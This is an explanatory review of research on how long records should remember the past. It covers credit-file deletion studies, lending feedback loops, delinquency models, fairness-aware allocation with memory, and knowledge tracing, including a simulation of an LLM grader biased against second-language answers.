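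A simple model shows the effect of a time limit. Suppose a person with a clean file has a 2 percent chance of defaulting each year, and a default on file raises that to 10 percent because borrowing becomes more expensive. If defaults stayed on file for life, a single one would raise the person's risk permanently. Under a seven-year rule, the file becomes clean after seven consecutive years without a default. The chance of that happening in the first seven years is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent, and the average time until the file is clean is 10.9 years. After that, the person's future risk is the same as that of someone who never defaulted.

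The model is Markov if the state is the number of years since the last default, with all clean files counted as one state. It is not path-dependent, because every default eventually stops affecting the risk. In the long run the person has a flag in 18 percent of years, or in 7 percent under a three-year rule. This assumes that the flag causes the extra risk. If it only identifies people who would have had a 10 percent chance of default anyway, deleting it will not lower their risk.

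### What happens when an entry disappears

Most Americans who go bankrupt file under Chapter 7 or Chapter 13 of the Bankruptcy Code. Chapter 7 filers give up any assets that the law does not protect, and Chapter 13 filers repay part of their debts over three to five years. Credit bureaus delete the bankruptcy flag from a Chapter 13 filer's report after seven years and from a Chapter 7 filer's after ten. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used this difference as an experiment. If, for example, Chapter 13 filers' scores rise by 12 points in the year their flags are deleted, and the scores of Chapter 7 filers who went bankrupt at the same time rise by 3, then deletion accounts for the other 9.

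The method, difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the deletion. They did so almost exactly in the years before it, which makes the assumption believable. In credit records for about 300,000 people, deleting the flag raised scores by 9 points, from an average of 594. Three years later, credit card limits were $1,328 higher, from a base of $2,784. The share of people with a mortgage rose by two percentage points within a year, but only among those whose flags were deleted between 2008 and 2011, when lenders had become much stricter.

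Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney followed 246,000 people whose flags disappeared between 2004 and 2013, and compared each person's file before and after. They also studied charge-offs, debts that a lender has written off as a loss. Briones (2025), in *Credit Scars*, studied student loans, on which more than one in five American borrowers default. Few borrowers succeed in using relief programmes, so most default records stay on file until the seven-year limit.

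| Study | What bureaus deleted | Change in score | Change in borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues | Chapter 13 bankruptcy flags | +9, from 594 | Card balances up 43% after three years |
| Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney | Bankruptcy flags | +14, from 596 | Balances on new cards up about 20% |
| Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney | Charge-offs | +15, from 579 | Balances on all cards up about 20% |
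| Briones | Student-loan defaults | About +15, from 555 | More mortgage, car and card debt |

Scores were bound to rise because the flag is an input to the formula, so the real evidence that the record affects what happens next is the rise in borrowing. That evidence is weakest in the second row, where total borrowing across old and new accounts showed no clear jump. A before-and-after comparison also cannot easily separate the effect of the deletion from the slow recovery that follows any bankruptcy, so the first row deserves the most weight.

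Deleting a bankruptcy flag changes a borrower's access to credit, but it does not seem to remove the extra risk of missed payments. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues could still see the deleted flags, although new lenders could not. Among people with similar earlier scores, those with a deleted flag were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card in the next three years than people who had never filed for bankruptcy, whose rate was 19.3 percent. For mortgages, the difference was 11.1 points, on a base of 11.7 percent. If the visible flag had been the only source of the extra risk, the difference should have shrunk towards zero. Some of it probably reflects differences between borrowers that existed before bankruptcy, though bankruptcy may also have done lasting damage that deleting the flag cannot undo.

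These experiments measure the effect of an old flag, but a fresh one does far more harm. De Giorgi and Naguib (2023), in *Life after (Soft) Default*, used records for about two million Americans to follow people after a first delinquency of 90 days or more. Scores fell by about 100 points at once. They rise by only 10 or 15 when bureaus delete the entry, so most of the penalty has already gone by then. Up to ten years after the delinquency, when the entry had disappeared, scores were still 16 points lower than those of comparable people, and yearly incomes were about $7,000 lower. The entry may have had lasting effects, or these people may have been heading for trouble before they missed a payment. De Giorgi and Naguib adjust for earlier credit scores and age but accept that their results are fundamentally descriptive.

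Swedish data show the same immediate response. Bos and Nakamura (2013), in *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, found that loan applications jumped when the last arrear left a person's file, and that borrowing then grew steadily. They also studied a change in October 2003, when the bureau stopped clearing old arrears once a year, usually on 31 December, and began deleting each one exactly three years after it arose. As a result, some people waited about five months longer than others for deletion. In the 2013 version of the study, those who waited longer got more credit afterwards, perhaps because they needed it more. But Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, cite a 2014 version as finding that shorter waits increased the supply of credit, so the effect of a few months' difference is unsettled.

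### Why jobs responded in Sweden and not in the United States

Employers in both countries check credit records. But when Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues linked 3.5 million bankruptcy filers to their tax records, they found that deleting the bankruptcy from a filer's credit record hardly affected employment or earnings. They estimate that deletion raised employment by 0.2 percentage points after three years, and they can rule out increases of more than 0.4 percentage points in employment or 0.4 percent in earnings. Eleven states restricted employers' credit checks during the period, and those laws had no detectable effect on employment.

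Bos and colleagues found a much larger effect among Swedes who had borrowed from pawnbrokers. Someone who defaulted in February 2000 carried the flag until the end of September 2003, while someone who defaulted in February 2001 carried it for exactly three years, about eight months less. The change made little or no difference for people who defaulted late in the year. Bos and colleagues could therefore compare early-year with late-year defaulters in both cohorts, which removes the effect of trends in the Swedish economy. Earlier deletion raised employment by about three percentage points in the year the flag disappeared. The effect was larger for people who gained more months, as expected if deletion caused it, and it was smaller a year later.

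Easier credit might have helped these people find work by paying for a move or a longer search. Bos and colleagues think employers' screening also played a part. Credit access improved everywhere, but employment rose only where unemployment was low, and self-employment fell even though it had become easier to borrow to start a business.

Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues attribute the difference between the countries to how common financial trouble is. In surveys from 2007 and 2008, 20.8 percent of American households were late on debt payments, while only 0.6 percent of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage and 0.7 percent on another loan. A bad record is therefore a much worse sign in Sweden. But the contrast is far smaller in Bos and Nakamura's figures. In the eight years before the financial crisis, about 9 percent of Americans and 6 percent of Swedes had a payment at least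 six months late on file. If employers react to what is on file, Bos and Nakamura's comparison is the relevant one, and the rarity of bad records in Sweden cannot explain much of the difference between the countries.

The age of the flag is at least as good an explanation, since the Swedish employers stopped seeing a three-year-old default and the American ones a seven-year-old bankruptcy. Old bankruptcies also barely predict employment. Three years later, the employment rate of Americans with a hidden flag was within 0.02 percentage points of other people's, so an employer lost nothing by ignoring the flag. The American result does not show that a recent default is harmless to a job applicant, and Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion.

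### Scores that start low and stay low

A low first credit score often persists for years, even though a bad start should eventually stop mattering if each entry expires. In *Born to Be (Sub)prime*, Bach, Campa and colleagues (2023) followed about 6,000 Americans who turned 18 in 2004. Of those whose first score was Poor (600 or below), 68 percent were still in that band at age 30, and only 18 percent had reached Good or better (661 and above).

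People have done little to earn their first credit score. More than half of these young people entered the market with a credit history longer than six months, which Bach and colleagues attribute to parents who had added them to an account as children. Those with an inherited history had first scores 58 points higher (645 versus 587), enough to move the average newcomer out of the Poor band.

Parents who can share a good credit history with their children differ from parents who can't, so comparing the two groups' children is a weaker natural experiment than it looks. Bach and colleagues suggest that credit scores may persist because they already contain a lot of information about how people will behave, or because a low score keeps people from getting the credit they would need to raise it.

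They also found that, among people who started in the Poor or Fair band, those with and without an inherited history had similar scores up to age 30. If the inherited points were pure luck, and scores later moved towards each person's own reliability, the people who inherited a history should have fallen behind, but they didn't. Either a higher starting score helped keep later scores high, which would be state dependence, or the inherited points weren't luck, because children of reliable borrowers tend to become reliable borrowers too.

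Bach and colleagues also tested how well early credit data predicts whether someone's score will be above or below 620 at age 30. A model given only the first score and the length of the oldest account classified 68 percent of people correctly, so its forecast for an 18-year-old is wrong almost a third of the time. A model with 13 years of credit behaviour got 85 percent right. They describe the simple model as 80 percent as accurate, which is generous, since guessing would be right about half the time. The simple model achieves about half of the fuller model's improvement over guessing.

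### What a stable gap can and cannot show

Bakker and colleagues linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million Americans. In the 2025 version of their study, White Americans' average score is 97 points higher than Black Americans' at age 30 and 92 points higher at age 60. The revised version, *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026), reports a gap of 95 points at age 25 and again 92 points at age 60.

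The credit files do not establish that early scores fix later ones. They run only from 2004 to 2020, so nobody in them was observed at both 30 and 60, and the comparison between those ages is partly between generations. Even a gap that lasted through the same people's lives would not settle the question. In the two-state chain, early scores soon stop mattering, but the long-run share of people rated high-risk is 40 percent if the yearly chance of moving from low to high risk is 0.2, and 25 percent if it is 0.1. Two groups with those chances would stay 15 percentage points apart in the long run, whatever their early scores.

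The revised study does follow individuals for a shorter time. It sorts people aged 23 to 30 in 2008 into five equal groups by score. The gap between the second and fourth groups narrowed from 134 points in 2008 to 122 in 2020. If it kept shrinking by the same percentage each year, it would take almost 90 years to halve.

The missed payments that separated these groups in 2008 had all disappeared from their credit files by 2020, because the law does not let a late payment stay on file for twelve years. The gap must have been sustained by new missed payments or by differences in things that do not expire, such as the age of accounts. Low scores could have caused the new missed payments by making credit expensive, but the evidence on how payment problems begin suggests a different cause. By age 30, 73 percent of Black Americans and 36 percent of White Americans had recently been at least 90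 days late on something. The most common source was unpaid phone, television and utility bills that had gone to collection, and the interest rate on a loan has little to do with whether someone first falls behind on those bills.

Bakker and colleagues trace much of the difference to childhood. They compared people who were different ages when their parents moved between counties, and found that children who spent longer in places where people pay their debts were more likely to pay their own. Childhood exposure accounts for at least 52 percent of the differences between home towns, while income and wealth account for at most 10 to 35 percent of the gaps between groups. Where someone grew up has lasting effects, but the credit score did not create those effects, and deleting entries would not remove them.

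Some feedback is still possible. The 2025 version finds that, among people with no late payments between 1997 and 2020, Black people scored about 13 points lower than White people in 2012. The difference must come from other parts of the file, such as balances, the share of their credit limits that people use, and the age of accounts. Those depend partly on how much credit lenders have offered before.

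### How a lender's ignorance can sustain itself

A loan can also harm the borrower's credit record. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu et al., 2018) models how one round of lending changes a group's credit scores. If repaying raises a score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100, lending raises the expected score only of people whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds. A rule that approves more applicants with a 60 percent chance, to help them, would lower their scores by 10 points on average. The model covers only one round, so it cannot show whether the damage fades or compounds.

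Bouyamourn and Tolbert study many rounds of lending, and the memory that matters in their model is the bank's. A mainstream bank and a subprime lender, which charges more, both consider applicants from two groups. Loans to the two groups earn the same average profit, but the mainstream bank overestimates how much the profit varies in the minority group and has a rule against taking large risks.

A version with one loan shows the mechanism. The loan earns $10 on average, and the bank must keep the chance of losing more than $20 at or below 5 percent. In a normal distribution, 5 percent of outcomes lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average, so the bank can lend only if

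σ ≤ (10 + 20)/1.645 = 18.2

where σ is the standard deviation that the bank believes in. The true value is 15, so a well-informed bank would lend. This bank believes it is 20, so it refuses. Because it makes no loans to the group, it sees no repayments and has no reason to revise its belief, and next year it refuses again. A subprime lender that can tolerate a loss of $25 has a limit of 21.3 and lends at its higher rate.

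This lock-in involves no chance events, so anyone who knew the bank's initial belief and its rule could predict the outcome perfectly. The process resembles the policing model in which an officer never returns to an area with no recorded incidents and so never finds any there.

Bouyamourn and Tolbert propose a temporary subsidy or guarantee that covers just enough of the risk for the bank to start lending. In the example, $2.90 a loan is enough, because it reduces the loss at the 5 percent mark from $22.90 to $20. The bank then sees actual repayments, its estimate falls towards 15, and the subsidy can end. How long this takes depends on how firmly the bank held its first belief. They give that belief the weight of a single observation, so one or two loans would usually correct it. If it had the weight of fifty, the bank would need about 32 loans on average.

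The model leaves out credit bureaus, which share repayment records among lenders, and assumes that only the bank that makes a loan learns whether the borrower repays. A mainstream bank can often see whether applicants have repaid other lenders, so the trap is most plausible for people whose lenders don't report to a bureau. The subsidy also works only if the group really is within the bank's limit. Bakker and colleagues found that among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 percent of Black borrowers and 47 percent of White borrowers fell at least 90 days behind within four years. Bouyamourn and Tolbert show that equally creditworthy people can remain shut out, but not how many people this affects.

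### Time already spent in arrears

Lenders often use multi-state models to forecast how individual borrowers move in and out of arrears. These models assign each loan a state, such as up to date, in default or paid off, and estimate the chance of each possible move between states. In the simplest version, a Markov chain, a loan that went into default last month has the same chance of recovery as one that has been in default for two years. A semi-Markov model lets the chance depend on the time already spent in the state. *Gone with the Record* (2022) gives a medical example in which a patient who has just fallen ill and one who has been ill for five months have the same label but may have different prospects.

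*Modelling the term-structure of default risk under IFRS 9* (Botha, Verster and Breedt, 2025) examines 20-year mortgages from a large South African bank. In an average month, 94.6 percent of loans in default stayed in default, 2.6 percent recovered, 1.5 percent were fully repaid, and the bank wrote off 1.2 percent. If a Markov chain with these fixed monthly chances were accurate, the times loans spend in default would follow an exponential curve, but Botha and colleagues found that they do not. Models whose chances varied with the economy and the features of the loans cut the average error in the monthly rates by 59 to 64 percent compared with the Markov chain. Much of that gain comes from the extra information, so it does not measure the importance of duration alone.

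The model can include duration in its state, just as an urn model can include the ball counts. If "in default for seven months" is a separate state, the model is Markov again. But this creates many more states, with fewer loans in each for estimating the transition probabilities.

A falling chance of recovery does not prove that time in arrears does harm. If half of the borrowers in arrears have a 35 percent chance of recovering each month and the other half have a 5 percent chance, and these chances never change, 20 percent of the whole group recover in the first month. By the fourth month, most of the faster-recovering half have left, and the rate among those who remain is 12 percent. A semi-Markov model would fit these data well and forecast the group correctly, yet no borrower's prospects have worsened, so this is another case of identical records from opposite causes.

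The same caution applies to *Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk* (2016), which estimated the chance of falling behind at under 0.5 percent for borrowers with no late payments in the past year and about 4 percent for those with one. The study calls mortgage risk path-dependent for this reason, but the result shows only that last year's payments help to forecast this year's, which is a memory of twelve months.

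*Semi-Structured Multi-State Delinquency Model for Mortgage Default* (Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and colleagues, 2026) fitted a four-state model to about 100,000 American mortgages and tested it on about 50,000 later ones. About half of the loans that were 30 to 59 days late returned to being less than 30 days late, and more than a third fell further behind. More than 60 percent of those that reached 60 to 89 days late went on to default. The chances of recovering from the 30-to-59-day stage, and of getting worse, were highest early in a loan's life and dropped sharply after about 20 months.

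But that clock measures the age of the mortgage. The model is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities change as the loan ages. It gives the same probabilities to a borrower who fell behind last month and one who has been behind for three months, if their loans are the same age and otherwise similar. Medina-Olivares and colleagues write that default is most likely soon after a loan becomes 60 days late, but a model with this clock cannot establish that. To learn whether recovery becomes harder the longer someone is in arrears, a lender needs a second clock that starts when the arrears do. According to Botha and colleagues, Kelly and O'Malley used the time a loan had spent in its current state in this way for Irish mortgages.

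### Whether the record should forget

The case against deletion rests on incentives and information. Bos and Nakamura summarise a theory by Elul and Gottardi (2007), in which a shorter penalty gives people less reason to avoid default in the first place. Lenders also learn less from a clean file if it may belong to someone whose defaults have expired, so they may offer less to everyone with a clean file. Bos and colleagues add that the threat of losing a job may help to sustain unsecured lending. But in Elul and Gottardi's theory, deletion also gives people who have defaulted a good name to protect, and so a reason to take more care.

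Deletion does remove useful information, as the hidden bankruptcy flags showed, but the effect on a whole group of applicants is small. If one in ten applicants with a given score had such a flag, the group's card delinquency rate would be about half a percentage point higher than if none did. Swedish arrears, which can be as minor as a parking fine missed three years earlier, look even less predictive than bankruptcies. Fewer than 27 percent of the people in Bos and Nakamura's study defaulted again within two years of deletion, and they did so less often than people with similar scores whose arrears were still on file. Deleting their arrears therefore seems to have made their scores more accurate.

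The effect on incentives is harder to measure. People whose arrears disappeared sooner acquired new ones somewhat faster, which fits the theory. But everyone in the Swedish comparisons had defaulted by 2001, and the government did not announce the change until March 2003, so the expectation of a shorter penalty could not have caused those defaults. The studies therefore cannot show whether that expectation makes people more likely to default, which is the main concern of those who oppose forgetting.

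In the small model from earlier, with a yearly default risk of 2 percent for people with clean files and 10 percent for those with flagged ones, a seven-year rule leads to 3.4 defaults per 100 people a year in the long run. A three-year rule leads to 2.6, provided that behaviour stays the same and the flag causes the extra risk. The shorter rule would lose this advantage if weaker incentives to repay raised the risk among people with clean files from 2 percent to about 2.8. If the flag only identifies riskier people, the shorter rule prevents no defaults, and any weakening of incentives is a net loss to lenders.

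## How much history a model must keep, in fair allocation and adaptive teaching

Credit law sets how long a missed payment stays on file, but the designers of most automated systems have to choose how much of the past to keep. A system with too little history cannot identify who has already lost out, while one with too much has more situations to learn about than it will ever encounter. The same choice arises in systems that allocate a scarce good over time and in tutoring software that picks a student's next exercise.

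### Why fairness depends on the whole sequence

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) compares two plans for sending 80,000 vaccine doses to countries A and B. The first sends 20,000 doses a month to A for two months and then does the same for B. The second sends 10,000 a month to each country for four months. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but under the first plan, people in B wait two months for their first doses.

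Their definitions start from a status function, which gives each party's standing after any sequence of events (here, the doses received so far), and a rule that turns the standings into a fairness score. They distinguish four kinds of fairness by when an assessor applies the rule:

- Long-term fairness looks only at the standings at the end.
- Periodic fairness looks at regular intervals, such as every month, and combines the results.
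- Anytime fairness looks after every single decision.
- Bounded fairness looks whenever a chosen condition holds, such as after each million doses.

If each month's score is the negative of the gap in doses, the plan that serves A first has monthly gaps of 20,000, 40,000, 20,000 and zero. This plan is perfectly fair in the long-term sense, but its scores add up to −80,000, while the even plan scores zero every month.

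*Credit Fairness* (2026) gives an example of how a memoryless rule can go wrong. Three people each put one unit of a resource into a shared pool in each of three rounds. Two of them want two units every round, while the third wants nothing in the first two rounds and six units in the last. A memoryless rule gives the two steady users 1.5 units each in the first two rounds and gives everyone one unit in the last. Each person asked for six units in total, but the steady users get four each and the third person, who had lent them resources, gets one.

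Memory does not guarantee fairness, however. *Temporal Fair Division* (2026) considers a planner who knows in advance which items will arrive and how much each person values them. A common standard of fairness requires that nobody prefer another person's share once some single item is removed from it. The planner can always meet this standard after every arrival when there are two people, but sometimes cannot when there are three or more.

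### Turning a history into a state

Most planning methods assume a Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

In one example, a baker gives one doughnut a day to Alice or Bob. If the state records only yesterday's recipient, the baker cannot tell whether Alice is level with Bob or ten doughnuts ahead. Alamdari and colleagues add a memory to the state, with a rule for updating it after each decision. Here the memory is the two totals, and the rule adds one to the recipient's total. This technique, called state augmentation, makes each person's standing a function of the current state, so ordinary planning methods apply.

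The size of the state depends on which summary the baker keeps. The table shows the number of different situations that could arise from the first day to the last.

| What the baker remembers | 10 days | 100 days | 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every recipient, in order | 2,047 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 2.1 × 10³⁰¹ |
| Alice's total and Bob's total | 66 | 5,151 | 501,501 |
| Alice's lead over Bob | 21 | 201 | 2,001 |

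If fairness means equal totals, the lead is enough. But if the baker wants to maximise the product of the totals, a common measure called Nash welfare, he or she needs to know more than the lead, because a lead of two could mean totals of 3 and 1 or of 50 and 48. The baker therefore has to define fairness before deciding what history to keep.

More people make the problem much harder. Alamdari and colleagues simulated a shop with five customers and 100 doughnuts, in which a doughnut is wasted if the chosen customer is not at the counter. There are about 97 million possible sets of customer totals. After each real step, the team's learning algorithm, FairQCM, also computes what would have happened if the customers had started that step with different totals, and learns from those cases too. It reached higher fairness scores than algorithms that learned only from real steps.

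### What a finite memory can track

Sometimes a very small memory is enough. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that earns a reward for delivering coffee to an office. Reaching the office earns the reward only if the robot has already collected the coffee, so its location alone does not determine the reward. They add a reward machine, a small automaton that changes state when certain events happen. Here it has one state for "no coffee yet" and another for "has coffee", and it stops if the robot breaks a decoration. On a floor of 100 squares, location and machine state make only 200 combinations while the task is under way, and the robot does not need to remember its route.

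A reward machine for the baker could have three working states: Alice one ahead, the two level, and Bob one ahead. It would give a reward each day until someone got two ahead, then stop permanently. These states are enough to enforce turn-taking for any number of years.

A finite machine doesn't have enough states to repair every large imbalance. If Alice gets n doughnuts in a row, the machine needs a different state for each n to record how many Bob is owed, and it eventually runs out. Alamdari and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. A finite memory can make a status function Markov only if the function has finitely many values and a finite automaton can recognise which histories lead to each one. Running totals don't meet this condition if the process can go on forever, though Alamdari and colleagues point out that real processes often stop before that matters. *Pushdown Reward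 Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions an extension that adds counters to the automaton, but the number of combined states then grows with the largest count.

### Letting the past fade

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, argue that this growth is a serious problem in practice. A system that keeps complete totals has what they call perfect recall. If each person can gain up to one unit per step, and the system records totals to the nearest tenth, it needs about 10 levels per person after one step and about 10,000 after a thousand. With n people, the number of combinations is the number of levels raised to the power n.

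Their alternative is to shrink the remembered total a little at each step before adding the latest gain:

Zₜ = γZₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here u is the gain, Z is the remembered total, and γ is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 1 the system has perfect recall, and at γ = 0 it keeps nothing from before the current step. For values in between, Z never exceeds 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this limit is 10, and a gain loses half its weight in about 6.6 steps. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 100 and the half-life is about 69 steps.

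Even when Z has a limited range, its exact value can contain the whole history. At γ = 0.5, if each gain is 0 or 1, Z is in effect the sequence of gains written as a binary number, so every sequence of a given length produces a different Z. Rounding Z to a fixed grid makes the state small, and discounting makes this fairly safe because old rounding errors fade along with old gains.

Kumar and Yeoh tested the idea with a simulated allocator that gave out two items per step among ten people, two of whom consistently got more value from them. They trained it for a million steps, in episodes of between 100 and 10,000 steps. Perfect recall worked well for episodes of up to about 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than no memory. Discounted memories still worked at 10,000 steps, though the best γ depended on the definition of fairness.

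This is evidence about what a learning algorithm can do, but it does not show that perfect recall is impractical in general. The allocator also had far fewer complete episodes to learn from when episodes were longer, since a million steps make 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000. A much simpler program could use perfect recall over any horizon without training, by giving each item to whoever has the lowest total.

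### What discounting gives up

In Kumar and Yeoh's example, Alice gets one doughnut a day for ten days before Bob arrives. A baker with perfect recall who always favours the person with the lower total gives Bob the next ten. With γ = 0.9, each doughnut counts for 10% less every day, so Alice's ten count as only 6.5 when Bob arrives. After Bob has had five, his remembered total is 4.1 and hers is 3.8, so the two start taking turns. Alice stays five or six doughnuts ahead permanently. If she had been alone for 100 days, Bob would get only seven in a row and she would stay more than 90 ahead.

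Kumar and Yeoh consider this an advantage, because Alice took nothing from Bob while he was absent and should not have to wait for him to catch up. They are right in that story, but the formula would give the same result if Bob had been at the counter for all 100 days and the baker had ignored him, because the memory contains only amounts. A system meant to compensate people for past mistreatment must also record the reason for each shortfall.

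The example also reverses the usual link between memory and path dependence. In criminal risk scores, permanent entries allow an early event to have a lasting effect. Under perfect recall, the baker's decisions depend on every past doughnut, so the totals end up level whatever happened early on. With discounting, older doughnuts eventually stop affecting the decisions, and the early difference in totals becomes permanent. The effect of forgetting therefore depends on whether a system uses the record to penalise people or to compensate them.

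Another way to limit memory is a sharp cut-off. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) defines fairness over a chosen window of past interactions. A window is easier to explain to the public than a discount factor, but it can need more memory. To keep a running total of who received the last ten doughnuts, the baker has to know who received the oldest one, because it drops out next, and therefore has to remember the recipients of all ten in order. With two people, that makes 1,024 possible states.

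### Feedback that a larger state may not capture

Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, argue that some feedback cannot be handled by enlarging the state. They simulate a lender whose approvals encourage a group to apply for loans and whose refusals discourage it. Their Remark 1 gives three reasons why adding each group's application rate to the state fails. The lender cannot observe the rate directly. A group that has stopped applying generates no data. And two lending policies that have agreed in every situation so far could still affect people's wealth differently, so the state would have to include the policy itself.

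This seems to contradict a theorem in *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator*. Wang and Li (2025) prove there that any decision process becomes Markov if its state is the entire history, including every past state, action and reward. Page had noted the same about processes in general.

The theorem still applies when the application rate is unobserved, because a lender can include in its state a probability for each possible rate, based on everything observed so far, and update it as applications arrive. The updating can be slow, and standard algorithms may handle it badly.

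No choice of state can solve the shortage of data, which was also a problem for the bank in Bouyamourn and Tolbert's model. The shortage limits what the lender can learn, but the process can be Markov even if nobody has enough data to estimate its probabilities.

The argument about policies is the strongest of the three. Two lenders could have identical records, each having refused every applicant from one group, but follow different rules. One would approve anyone in the group who earned over $50,000, though no such person has applied, and the other would refuse everyone in the group. If people respond only to past decisions, both lenders will receive the same applications next year. If people read the lending rules before applying, the first lender will receive more, and nobody could predict the difference from past decisions. Wang and Li's theorem does not cover this case, because the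 next step depends on the lending rule, which is not part of the history. A modeller could include the rule in the history by treating the choice of rule as an action, but the lender would then be choosing among entire rules instead of deciding on one applicant at a time.

Remark 1 is right about people who react to the policy itself, so it partly applies to Palit and colleagues' general equations, where applications respond to the policy's probability of approving people. In their simulator, borrowers react only to the policy's results. A group's application rate depends on its average wealth and its past approvals, with each approval's influence decaying exponentially. As in PredPol's forecast, the decaying influences add up to one number, which the lender could calculate from its own records. If the state includes this number for each group, along with everyone's wealth and fixed financial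 characteristics, the simulated process is Markov under any policy.

The experiments cannot show how much history a model must keep, because they compare learning methods, not states. When Palit and colleagues penalised the wealth gap between men and women, a method that allowed for borrowers' reactions ended with an average gap of 46.5, against 745 for a standard method, whose results had a standard deviation of 1,288 across ten runs.

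### One probability per skill

A tutoring system also has to act on a student's knowledge, which it cannot observe and must infer from their answers. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1994, does this with a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen Markov chain produces visible results. For each skill, the chain has two states, learned and not learned, and the results are right and wrong answers.

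The model has four parameters. In the version in Saputra's *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History* (2026), a student has a 20 percent chance of knowing the skill at the start and a 15 percent chance of learning it at each exercise. A student who doesn't know the skill guesses correctly 20 percent of the time, and one who knows it answers incorrectly 10 percent of the time.

Take a new student, Maya. The chance that she knows the skill and answers correctly is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. The chance that she doesn't know it and guesses correctly is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. If her answer is right, Bayes' rule gives the chance that she already knew the skill:

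0.18/(0.18 + 0.16) = 0.53

The chance that she learned it from the exercise adds 0.47 × 0.15, bringing the total to 0.60. If her answer is wrong, the same calculation gives 0.18.

The tutor only has to store that single probability. Maya's latest answer alone would not be enough, because a right answer means more from a student who has been doing well. The probability also partly reflects the order of her answers. The tutor's estimate is 28 percent if Maya gets one exercise right and the next wrong, but 57 percent if she gets the first wrong and the next right. A Pólya urn would treat the two records identically, but here the later answer counts for more because she may have learned something in between.

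### Reading the whole record

Standard Bayesian knowledge tracing treats each skill separately, so a student's trouble with fractions does not affect the forecast for decimals. Deep knowledge tracing feeds the whole sequence of exercises and answers, across all skills, into a recurrent neural network. The network keeps a list of numbers, often hundreds, and updates it after every answer. Like Bayesian knowledge tracing, it compresses history into a state of fixed size, but it learns from data what to keep. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) notes that a student's level of mastery is hard to read from those numbers.

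Saputra compared methods on records from ASSISTments, an online tutoring platform, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. On data from 2009, Bayesian knowledge tracing scored 0.202 after tuning and a recurrent network scored 0.180. A simpler statistical model that counted a student's past successes and failures on the skill in question scored 0.198, and adding counts from other skills improved that to 0.193.

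Saputra then gave three models the same 20 most recent answers from each student, using data from 2015. A simple model that accounted for order did best, at 0.1739, followed by the recurrent network at 0.1751 and a model based on counts at 0.1767. Much of the network's earlier advantage therefore probably came from having more history. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016) had already argued in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* that shallow models could match deep ones while being easier to interpret. All these differences are small, and they concern predicting the next answer, which may not be what matters most when a tutor also decides what the student does next.

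### A biased grader and a simulated class

When a language model grades free-text answers, its mistakes enter the record. In *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026) simulated students and a tutor whose grader wrongly rejects some correct answers from one group. The results show what follows from assumptions about learning and are not evidence of harm to real students.

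To choose a realistic error rate, they wrote 40 correct answers in Standard American English and rewrote each with features of second-language English. They asked three small language models to grade both versions, ignoring grammar. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rejected two of the second-language answers and none of the standard ones. Phi-4-mini-instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct rejected none. The simulation's 5 percent error rate therefore comes from two answers graded by one model. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.5), and the 95 percent confidence interval for Qwen's rejection rate runs from about 0.6 to 17 percent. The evidence for a milder bias is somewhat better, since Qwen was less confident in the second-language version for 95 percent of the answers.

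The simulated class has 10,000 students, a fifth of them in the affected group, and both groups start with the same range of abilities. The tutor sets each exercise at the student's estimated ability, and students learn most when the difficulty matches their true ability. Kamalov and colleagues estimated ability with either a simple tracker, which keeps one number per student and adjusts it after each mark, or a deep knowledge tracing network, which keeps 200 numbers per student.

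After 100 exercises with the simple tracker, the affected students' true ability averaged 88 on a scale of 0 to 100, but the tracker estimated it at 59. For the other students, the figures were 92 and 68. Most of the 29-point error arose because the tracker lagged behind everyone who was improving. The biased grading added about five points to the error and reduced true ability by about four.

The next table shows how much more each method underestimated the affected group than the other students, averaged over the 100 exercises, and how far the affected group's true ability fell behind by the end. Both are in points on the same scale.

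| Correct answers marked wrong | Tracker: extra underestimate | Tracker: ability gap | Network: extra underestimate | Network: ability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.7 | 3.8 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| 10% | 9.4 | 8.9 | 3.1 | −0.1 |
| 20% | 17.4 | 20.6 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 22.4 | 30.6 | 9.1 | 8.6 |

At the measured error rate, the network still slightly underestimated the affected students, but they learned as much as everyone else. However, the network had an unrealistic advantage because Kamalov and colleagues trained it on perfectly graded records from the same simulated world. A real tutor would learn from records that already contained the grader's mistakes.

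The harm arises because the tutor matches difficulty to ability by aiming for the student to get half the exercises right. If the grader rejects 5 percent of correct answers, an affected student has to answer 52.6 percent correctly for half to count, so the tutor settles on exercises about 15 points too easy. The effect on ability depends on how quickly students stop learning from easy work, which Kamalov and colleagues had to assume. When they assumed students could still learn at a quarter of the normal speed from badly matched exercises, the ability gap fell from 3.8 points to 0.8, although the tracker still underestimated the affected students by more than 30 points.

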